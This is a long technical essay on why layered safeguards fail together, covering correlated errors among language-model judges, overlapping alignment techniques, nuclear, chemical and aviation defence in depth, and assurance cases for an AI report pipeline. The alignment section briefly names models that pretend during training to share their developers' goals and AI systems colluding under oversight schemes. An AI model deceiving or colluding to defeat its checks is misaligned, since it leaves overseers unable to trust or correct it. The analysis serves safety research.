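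Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Many of the faults that made their programs fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They also cite a NASA-led experiment that one of the critics had taken part in. It used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

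The evidence supports Knight and Leveson's narrow conclusion that engineers cannot assume failures are independent, but it does not settle how far a stricter process could reduce shared failures. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still describes the matter as debatable, and Lyu was one of the original critics.

Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Versions from similar models may share more faults than versions from separate human teams.

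### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

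Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently answered incorrectly. On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer, and on six others, 36 did. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed.

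Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

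Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation *ρ* between *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. This number is 1.4 for these three judges. The table compares this panel with others on the same pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
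| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding weaker models to the panel of six made it more independent and slightly more accurate, but the three strongest judges did better on their own. On a second test, of answer safety, the panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. Independence therefore helps only if the extra judges are also accurate enough on the task.

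*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar dependence among nine older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

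The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different families. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more correlated. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

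Taking a majority vote can be worse than relying on the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. A developer needs questions with trusted answers to find out which model is best.

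Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models made the same mistake. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. In a pipeline where one company's models both write and review the reports, the reviewing model may approve errors it would have made itself.

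### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If the ten always failed together, they would do so 10% of the time, and using all of them would be no safer than using one.

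Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. The most common rewards a model for answers that people prefer, another uses an AI model's preferences instead, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to their analysis, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

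- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging whether work is good is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Six of the seven techniques could fail under the last condition. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Developers might reject it, though, because it would probably be less capable than ordinary models.

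Dung and Mai see promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and change the internal activity linked to a behaviour. By Dung and Mai's ratings, only one of the seven conditions could make both techniques fail, namely that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. However, nobody has shown that the two are compatible in practice.

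Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on argument rather than measurement. They list shared conditions without estimating how likely each one is or how often a technique would fail under it. A few ratings in their table are also inconsistent with the text. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. The table shows this technique as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. The case for caution about the three common techniques does not depend on those ratings.

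### Ways to make checks more independent

Giving checks different information can make them much more independent. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, the numeric matcher had reference data and the model judge did not. On the Researcher's output, the share of errors that both checks missed was exactly what would be expected if they were independent, but that match did not last.

| Output examined | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
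|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Analyst | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Writer | 16.4% | 23.7% |
| Reviewer | 16.2% | 23.7% |

A likely reason is that later agents reworded or omitted figures, which hid the errors from both detectors. Two checks that fail independently at one handoff can therefore miss the same errors at the next.

Two language models with the same information were less independent, even on the Researcher's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 errors and Qwen3.5-397B missed 45. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 12 in common, but they had 30. Neither model had the filings, so both could miss a wrong amount that looked believable.

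Checking by a different method can also help. For example, a program can recalculate a growth rate that a model has judged by reading. But two methods can still share a weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised models as graders and found that their errors were correlated. The study could not determine whether the cause was overly literal reading, similar training or disagreement among the human graders who set the correct marks.

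Changing only the prompt may do little to reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, small open models with different prompt styles shared as many errors as those with the same style. Using a different model family doesn't guarantee independent errors either, as the results for GPT, Claude and Grok show. The correlation between the errors of the strongest models and those of the small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were also wrong much more often.

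People can bring knowledge that a model lacks, but they share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on his tests, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. Two people who read the same AI-written summary will both miss anything it omits. A second reviewer should therefore start from the original sources and record her verdict before she sees the first reviewer's.

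Shared incentives can make checks fail together even when the reviewers, methods and information differ. If everyone who can stop a release also has to meet its deadline, they may all excuse the same warning sign. NASA's board found that concern about cost and schedule had discouraged independent tests of the Hubble mirror. At least one reviewer should answer to someone who is not responsible for the deadline.

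### Testing whether checks fail together

To measure dependence, a tester can plant defects, run each check separately on the same items and count how many defects all the checks miss. If two checks each miss 20% of 500 defects, they would both miss about 20 if they were independent. A count of 50 would be strong evidence of a shared cause, and the tester may be able to identify it by reading those 50 cases. The tester should also compare the results for each kind of defect, since checks can be independent for wrong percentages but share most of their misses for wrong dollar amounts.

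Weak dependence is much harder to detect. With β at 10%, two such checks would both miss 5.2% of defects instead of 4%, and a tester would need roughly a thousand planted defects to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Yet the same β more than triples the share of defects that three checks would all miss if they were independent. A small test that finds no dependence is therefore not enough to justify multiplying the miss rates.

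Planted defects also cannot expose a fault in something that the tester and the checks all rely on. If the tester confirms her sound cases with the same wrong reference data that the checks use, their results will appear to match hers despite the error. She can list what each check depends on, such as a database, a prompt, a model or a person's interpretation of the task. She can then corrupt each shared item in a test copy of the pipeline and see whether any check detects the change. Chemical plants have formal rules for deciding when a safeguard counts as independent.

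### Estimating defects from overlap

Two reviewers can estimate how many defects a document contains by comparing what they found. Suppose one finds 20 defects and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If her 15 are also half of all the defects, the document contains 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain. In general, the estimated number remaining is the number that only the first reviewer found, multiplied by the number that only the second found, divided by the number that both found.

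Estimating the number of missed defects from the overlap between two reviewers' findings assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If some defects are hard for both reviewers to find, they will mostly find the same easy ones, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low.

Singh and Pawar knew how many errors they had planted, so their data show how low it can be. The table shows the result of applying the formula to three pairs of the models that judged the Researcher's output.

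| Pair of models | Errors found by both | Estimated errors remaining | Actual errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B | 236 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 212 | 9 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166 | 7 | 72 |

For all six pairs of the four models, the true number of defects remaining was about five to ten times the estimate. A low estimate from two similar reviewers is therefore weak evidence that few defects remain, while a high one is a good reason to keep looking. But if the reviewers look for different things, for example if one concentrates on figures and the other on references, they will find few of the same defects, and the estimate may be far too high.

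## How nuclear, chemical and aviation engineers layer protection

A protection layer is a safeguard meant to stop an accident even if the other safeguards fail. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and airliners all have several, partly because nobody can test a whole plant or aircraft long enough to show that a disaster is sufficiently rare. Each industry has its own way of deciding how many layers are enough and how good each must be.

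### Five levels of defence in a nuclear plant

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the plant must keep cooling it and containing the radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, calls its approach defence in depth. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels of protection, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

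| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Pipes made from proven materials, with wide safety margins |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | A system that automatically limits reactor power or coolant pressure |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control more severe accidents and limit the release of radioactive material | Filtered vents that relieve pressure in the containment, the structure around the reactor |
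| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation and restrictions on food |

The main rule is that a failure at one level, or even failures at several, should not put the later levels at risk. Prevention still comes first, because engineers can predict a plant's behaviour much better under normal conditions than during an accident. Two other rules discourage operators from relying on the later levels. A plant must not keep running without one level just because the others still work, and plans for managing severe accidents must not be used to excuse design weaknesses.

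Independent levels also make reliability easier to demonstrate. Suppose a plant needs its safeguards to fail together no more than once in a million demands. Three independent levels could achieve this if each failed once in 100 demands. Engineers could support that figure with about 300 failure-free trials of each level, whereas a single level would need about 3 million. According to the IAEA, each component needs only moderate reliability when there are several independent levels, so engineers can observe its failure rate in practice.

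The levels cannot always be fully independent. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly broke, the later levels might not be enough. Designers therefore take several precautions against that event, including careful choice of materials, extra margins and regular inspection. Current design rules, which the IAEA quotes in a 2024 guide to assessing defence in depth, require levels to be independent "as far as is practicable".

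The guide also includes a method for finding gaps. For each level, assessors list the safety functions the plant must maintain, what could threaten each function, how that threat could arise and what would prevent it. For example, a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to slow the nuclear reaction, might withdraw from the core by mistake. Precautions include monitoring the rod's position, limiting its speed and installing a fast shutdown system. Assessors can then see which threats lack adequate precautions. They could not learn this by counting safeguards.

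### One flood at Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011 began with an earthquake that the plant's safeguards handled well. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and when the earthquake cut off external power, emergency diesel generators started at all six reactors.

The tsunami arrived about 40 minutes later. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the seawalls could protect against a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres. They held back the first wave, but the second reached 14 to 15 metres, flooded the site and damaged safeguards at several levels.

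| Safeguard | Effect of the flood |
|---|---|
| Seawater pumps | The pumps failed, so the reactors and most of the generators lost their cooling water |
| Thirteen emergency generators | Only one could still supply power |
| Batteries for instruments and controls | Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power within about 15 minutes |
| Plans for severe accidents | Operators at Units 1 and 2 could not read the water level or pressure in the reactors |

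Three of the generators used air cooling and did not need the seawater pumps. Flooding still disabled two of them because their electrical equipment was in a basement. The third, at Unit 6, was in a separate building on higher ground and kept running. It supplied Unit 6 and, through an existing cable link, could also supply Unit 5.

Level 4 depended on the same electricity. Operators at Unit 1 prepared to pump in water with fire engines, but the engines could do this only when the reactor's pressure was below about 8 bar, and it was near 70 bar. The valves that would have lowered the pressure needed power. The core was probably damaged four to five hours after the tsunami, and the first water went in after about 12 hours. Fuel melted in three reactors, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

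The IAEA had warned of such a failure in 1996, when it said that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had also made a trial calculation with a 2002 earthquake model, which produced flood levels similar to those of 2011. TEPCO was still studying the matter when the tsunami struck and had added no interim protection. Japanese regulations did not require operators to reassess such hazards regularly. The IAEA says a major factor was the widespread belief in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

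The IAEA concluded that defence in depth remains valid but needs more independence and diversity at every level. *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) keeps the five levels as the starting point for small modular reactors, a group of newer designs. The IAEA warns that these reactors may be more prone to common-cause failures because several on one site can share a control room or a cooling pool.

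### Layer of protection analysis in chemical plants

Chemical engineers often quantify how much protection their layers provide. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, described the standard method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). An analyst takes one scenario at a time, with a single cause and a single consequence. She estimates how often the cause occurs, multiplies this by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed, and compares the result with the accident rate the company will tolerate.

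A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it meets three criteria:

- It can prevent the accident by itself, which includes acting in time.
- It does not depend on the cause of the scenario or on any other layer in the calculation.
- The company can audit it, using tests and records to confirm that it works as well as claimed.

A warning sign or a training course usually fails the first test because it may make accidents less common but cannot stop one that has already begun.

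Suppose a hypothetical tank of flammable liquid overfills if its level controller fails, which happens once in ten years. The first layer is an alarm with its own sensor, which prompts an operator to stop the pump. The second is an overflow pipe to a spare tank. Each layer fails one time in ten, so the expected rate of spills is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

or one in 1,000 years. If the company tolerates one in 100,000 years, spills are 100 times too frequent. Engineers could close this gap by adding an automatic shutdown that fails no more than once in every 100 times it is needed. Such a system, called a safety instrumented function, consists of a sensor, a controller that makes the decision and a valve that stops the flow.

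The calculation is very sensitive to the second criterion. If the alarm used the level controller's sensor, a stuck sensor could overfill the tank and keep the alarm silent, so the analyst could not count the alarm as a layer against that cause. With only the overflow pipe left, the expected rate would be one spill in 100 years and the gap would be 1,000.

*Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by UK regulators, describes an accident of this kind at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. A tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, so the alarms that relied on it did not sound. The tank also had a switch that was meant to be an independent layer of protection, stopping the flow at a very high level. Staff had left the switch inoperable because they did not know that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in position. The petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour,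 which exploded and injured 43 people. Testing the complete shutdown with the switch as staff normally left it could have shown that it did not work.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use a safety integrity level (SIL) to describe how reliable a safety instrumented function must be. The following ranges come from IEC 61511, the international standard for such functions in chemical plants and similar facilities.

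| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The gap of 100 is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. An engineer would probably choose SIL 2, because a function that only just closed the gap would leave no room for error in the estimates. One likely error is overlooking a shared cause of failure. If a tenth of each existing layer's failures had a shared cause, the beta-factor model would give a 1.8% chance of both failing together, up from 1%. The gap would then be 181, which SIL 1 could not close.

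A safety function's level also depends on how often the company tests it. A shutdown valve can rust in place for months without anyone noticing, because it rarely moves. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year and repair any fault they find. A fault then lasts about half a year on average before the next test, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time, which meets a target of 1 in 100. If staff tested it only every five years, the figure would be about 5%, and the valve would miss the target.

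These calculations leave out accidents that nobody thought of. They also treat each scenario separately, so the company has to add the scenarios together to know its total risk. If ten causes could each lead to the same fire once in 100,000 years, the fire would be expected once in 10,000 years. The estimates are usually accurate only to about a factor of ten. Even so, a written list of causes and layers gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, such as the claim that the alarm has its own sensor.

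IEC 61511 advises companies to avoid designs that need a SIL 4 function if they reasonably can. A plant with such a design would depend too heavily on one system, whose claimed failure rate would be very difficult to confirm. Storing less of the dangerous substance or adding a different kind of protection layer would usually be better.

### How the severity of a failure sets aviation's requirements

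Aircraft developers begin by listing the functions of the aircraft and its systems and asking what would happen if each one stopped working or acted when it should not. They then classify the severity of the worst effect. Under *ARP4754B* (2023), a guideline from the engineering body SAE International, this classification determines the development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be.

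*DO-178C* (2011), from the US aviation standards body RTCA, applies the same five levels to software. It sets objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Software objectives | Objectives that need independence |
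|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

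Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires independent checks for many more of them. Developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, which helps reviewers find functions that nobody asked for.

Level A also has the strictest rule for test coverage. Suppose the panels that slow an aircraft after landing should rise only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. At level C, tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of each decision, which two tests can do here. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. A decision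 with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can meet the level A rule.

Independence between systems can reduce the level each one needs. If two independent systems would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754B allows developers to build both to level B instead of one to level A. They first have to show that the two are unlikely to share a development error. Writing two programs separately does not establish this, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs showed.

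### Why software has no failure rate

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to the failure of an aircraft function. Engineers can calculate hardware's contribution from the measured failure rates of its parts. Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same faults. It fails in situations that its developers handled wrongly, so its failure rate depends on how often those situations occur. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is far too low to confirm by testing.

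DO-178C therefore does not assign failure rates to its levels. A developer who completes all 71 objectives cannot, on that basis, claim that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours or enter such a number in the aircraft's safety calculation. Regulators instead accept the completed objectives as evidence of careful work.

This approach has two weaknesses. Nobody has measured how much each objective reduces the rate of dangerous faults, so confidence in the levels rests largely on engineering judgement and airliners' good safety record. The software objectives also mostly concern verification, which cannot reveal a wrong requirement. ARP4754B addresses this by requiring developers to validate the requirements, including the assumptions behind them. Failures in such validation had contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

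### An assumption about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which was meant to move the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

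Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and had classified the failure as major in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, pull the nose back up and correct the position of the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019).

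Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. The accident crews faced a shaking control column, which warns of a possible stall, along with alerts about unreliable speed and altitude, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The classification affected the design because US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, found that using a single sensor had met all certification requirements, based on incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond. The committee noted that these assumptions were consistent with the industry guidelines of the time.

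The assumption remained in place through several later decisions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by a committee of the US House of Representatives, traces many of them.

| Date | Decision or evidence | What happened to the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and Boeing recorded the outcome as catastrophic | Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond quickly |
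| 2016 | Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the most it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | It kept the classification |
| 2016 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Pilots were expected to handle a failure of a function they did not know about |
| 2017 | The FAA certified the aircraft | The assumption became part of an approved design |
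| November 2018 | After the first crash, the FAA told crews to follow an existing emergency procedure | Safety still depended on the crew's response |

Each decision after 2012 gave Boeing or the FAA a reason to test how ordinary crews would respond to the complete failure, with all its warnings. The more powerful version of MCAS gave the clearest reason, because it made a larger movement and left pilots less time to correct it. But the decision-makers largely treated the earlier classification as settled. Some FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know about the 2016 extension, so they could not have questioned its effect.

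The assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, helped them. The Indonesian investigators also found maintenance and crew problems, including a replacement sensor that was off by 21 degrees. These problems help explain the accident, but a safety assessment has to allow for imperfect maintenance and ordinary crews.

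More thorough checking of the code would probably not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS worked as specified. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the aircraft's nose rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to counteract it. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason described accidents like these as failures of several defences at once. He developed the idea in *Human Error* (1990), and in *Human error: models and management* (2000) he compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

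Reason distinguished two sources of holes in the layers. Active failures are mistakes or violations by people directly involved, such as a technician who sets a sensor wrongly. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers or regulators, and can go unnoticed for years. The decision to put electrical equipment in a basement at Fukushima and the 737 MAX's dependence on one sensor were both latent conditions. The distinction matters for prevention because correcting the technician would leave the single-sensor design in place, where it could cause another accident.

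The Swiss cheese model can also make a system look safer than it is. If the holes moved randomly and independently, each extra slice would make an accident much less likely. But one latent condition can open holes in several defences, as Reason recognised, and drawing the slices separately makes this easy to forget. The flood at Fukushima is easier to understand as one event that damaged most of the defences together.

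### Objections to adding layers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and a problem in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. A new safety device may prevent one kind of failure, but it also adds parts and interactions.

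Perrow gives the example of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Late in the project, its designers added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The accident would not have happened without the added safeguard.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems with US nuclear weapons. The US Air Force kept a bomber carrying nuclear weapons in the air near an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was a backup meant to prevent false alarms by confirming that the radar had not been destroyed. In January 1968 it crashed a few miles from the base. Its weapons did not produce a nuclear explosion, but Sagan argues that if one had, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and wrongly concluded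 that an attack had begun.

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities, Sagan described two ways backups change people's behaviour. People may do less because they expect someone else to catch a problem, and organisations may take more risks because they feel better protected. The first effect can cancel the benefit of a second check. In the worked example, two independent reviewers would together miss 16% of defective reports. If each relaxed and caught 35% instead of 60%, they would together miss 42%, slightly more than the 40% that one careful reviewer misses.

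Nancy Leveson, who worked with Knight on the experiment with separately written programs, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can arise between parts that all work as specified. A probable example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. Investigators concluded that the lander's legs most likely triggered brief signals from the ground-detecting sensors as they unfolded, and that the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Adding a second copy of the sensors or the software would not have helped, because both behaved as expected and the software was not required to ignore the early signals.

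Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her method starts with the losses people want to prevent and maps who or what controls each process, including managers and regulators. For every command, analysts ask whether it could be dangerous for the controller to fail to give it, give it when it is not needed, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. They then look for possible causes, such as false feedback. For MCAS, analysts asking the second question would identify the danger of an unneeded nose-down command, and their search for causes would include a faulty sensor. A good conventional analysis could also find this, and Boeing did consider unintended activation. Leveson's method differs by including the pilots' understanding and the information they receive in the analysis.

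### Replies from defenders

Defenders of layered protection point out that later layers often work when earlier ones fail. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor lost cooling and much of its core melted, but the IAEA notes that the containment prevented radioactive releases to the environment. Chernobyl had no containment vessel, and its 1986 accident caused a very large release. The two accidents had different causes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of containment. But a strong structure around a reactor can limit the harm from accidents that its designers did not foresee, which partly answers Perrow and Leveson.

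Fukushima is also evidence for well-separated layers. The generator at Unit 6 survived because it differed from most of the others in cooling and location. The earthquake and tsunami affected four other nuclear plants on the same coast to different degrees, and all their operating reactors shut down safely.

Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the main terms of Perrow's theory are poorly defined and that it explains only a small share of accidents. He thought that even Three Mile Island, which inspired the theory, had ordinary management causes, such as a failure to learn from earlier warnings. If he is right, better management could prevent many accidents that the theory might treat as unavoidable.

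Some organisations also seem to avoid the complacency that Sagan describes. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of US aircraft carriers, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts found that even the most junior person on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Crews had overlapping duties and watched one another closely, so redundancy encouraged attention. Sagan replies that such openness is hard to maintain, and that the military organisations he studied sometimes hid or reinterpreted near-accidents. The carrier researchers chose organisations that performed well, so their study shows that redundancy can work well, but not how often it does.

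In *Revisiting the Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents* (2006), Reason wrote with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès that his model was mainly a way of explaining accidents to people and was never meant as a detailed method of analysis. Engineers can therefore keep using it to explain accidents and use other methods to find shared causes and dangerous interactions.

Much of the disagreement concerns how people use layers. The rules in all three industries already address some of the objections. Nuclear operators may not run a plant with a level of protection missing, chemical companies may not count an alarm that shares the failed sensor, and aircraft developers must validate their assumptions. But TEPCO had calculated a much higher wave than its plant was designed for, staff at Buncefield had a separate shutdown switch, and Boeing had recorded a simulator result as catastrophic. In each case, nobody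 made sure in time that the warning led to a change or that the safeguard worked.

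## Building the case that a pipeline is reliable

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The people who write the case record in advance what their confidence rests on, so that people can recognise a contrary finding, such as TEPCO's flood calculation, when it arrives.

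### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

The claim specifies the system, its use and the failure rate its users can accept. The evidence consists of measurements and records, and the argument gives the reasons they support the claim. For example, an audit of 500 reports supports a claim about next year's reports only if those reports resemble the audited ones.

Engineers call a doubt that could defeat the claim a "defeater". Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, such as a new audit that finds twice as many defects as the claim allows. Others remove support for it. If an audit that supported the claim turns out to have used the same faulty database as the pipeline, the claim may still be true, but the audit no longer helps establish it. Whoever builds the case should list the defeaters they can think of, then answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt.

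*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes safety cases as one way developers of the most capable AI models can explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases that would ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure by counting catastrophes. The claim about financial reports in the worked example is much more modest, and a team can test it directly.

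### A case for the financial reports

Suppose a bank uses the three-stage pipeline to summarise the annual filings of listed US manufacturers for its loan officers. The officers reopen the filing before they commit any money, so a wrong report usually wastes an hour or two of work. The bank decides it can tolerate defects in 5% of approved reports. It then has to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5% for this model version, these prompts and this kind of company. If a report could trigger a payment by itself, the bank would need a much lower limit and much more evidence.

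The team then lists the defects that could make a report wrong for this purpose. To find them, it uses traces of past failures and asks the loan officers which mistakes have misled them. The list includes figures from the wrong line or year, skipped filings, arithmetic errors, causes stated without a source, and important facts buried in the report. An annual filing can also be out of date. The bank excludes that problem from the claim and prints the filing's date at the top of every report.

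Next come the measurements, all invented here. The last column shows the unfavourable end of what each result is compatible with, at 95% confidence.

| Measurement | Result | Unfavourable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that each stage adds | 50 in 1,000 outputs (5%) | 6.3% |
| Planted defects that each stage check catches and the pipeline repairs | 225 of 300 (75%) | 70% |
| Reports with defects that escaped the stage checks, which the final reviewer rejects | 60 of 200 (30%) | 25% |
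| Sound reports that the final reviewer rejects | 30 of 300 (10%) | 13% |

The third row shows how much the checks overlap. The reviewer catches only 30% of the defective reports that remain after the stage checks, half her usual 60%.

The team calculates the remaining defect rate from the 3.7% of reports that are still defective after the three stage checks. The reviewer caught 30% of defective reports when measured, which would leave 2.9% of approved reports defective. If she caught 60%, the figure would be 1.7%. Using the unfavourable limit for all four measurements gives 4.8%, which leaves almost no margin for kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

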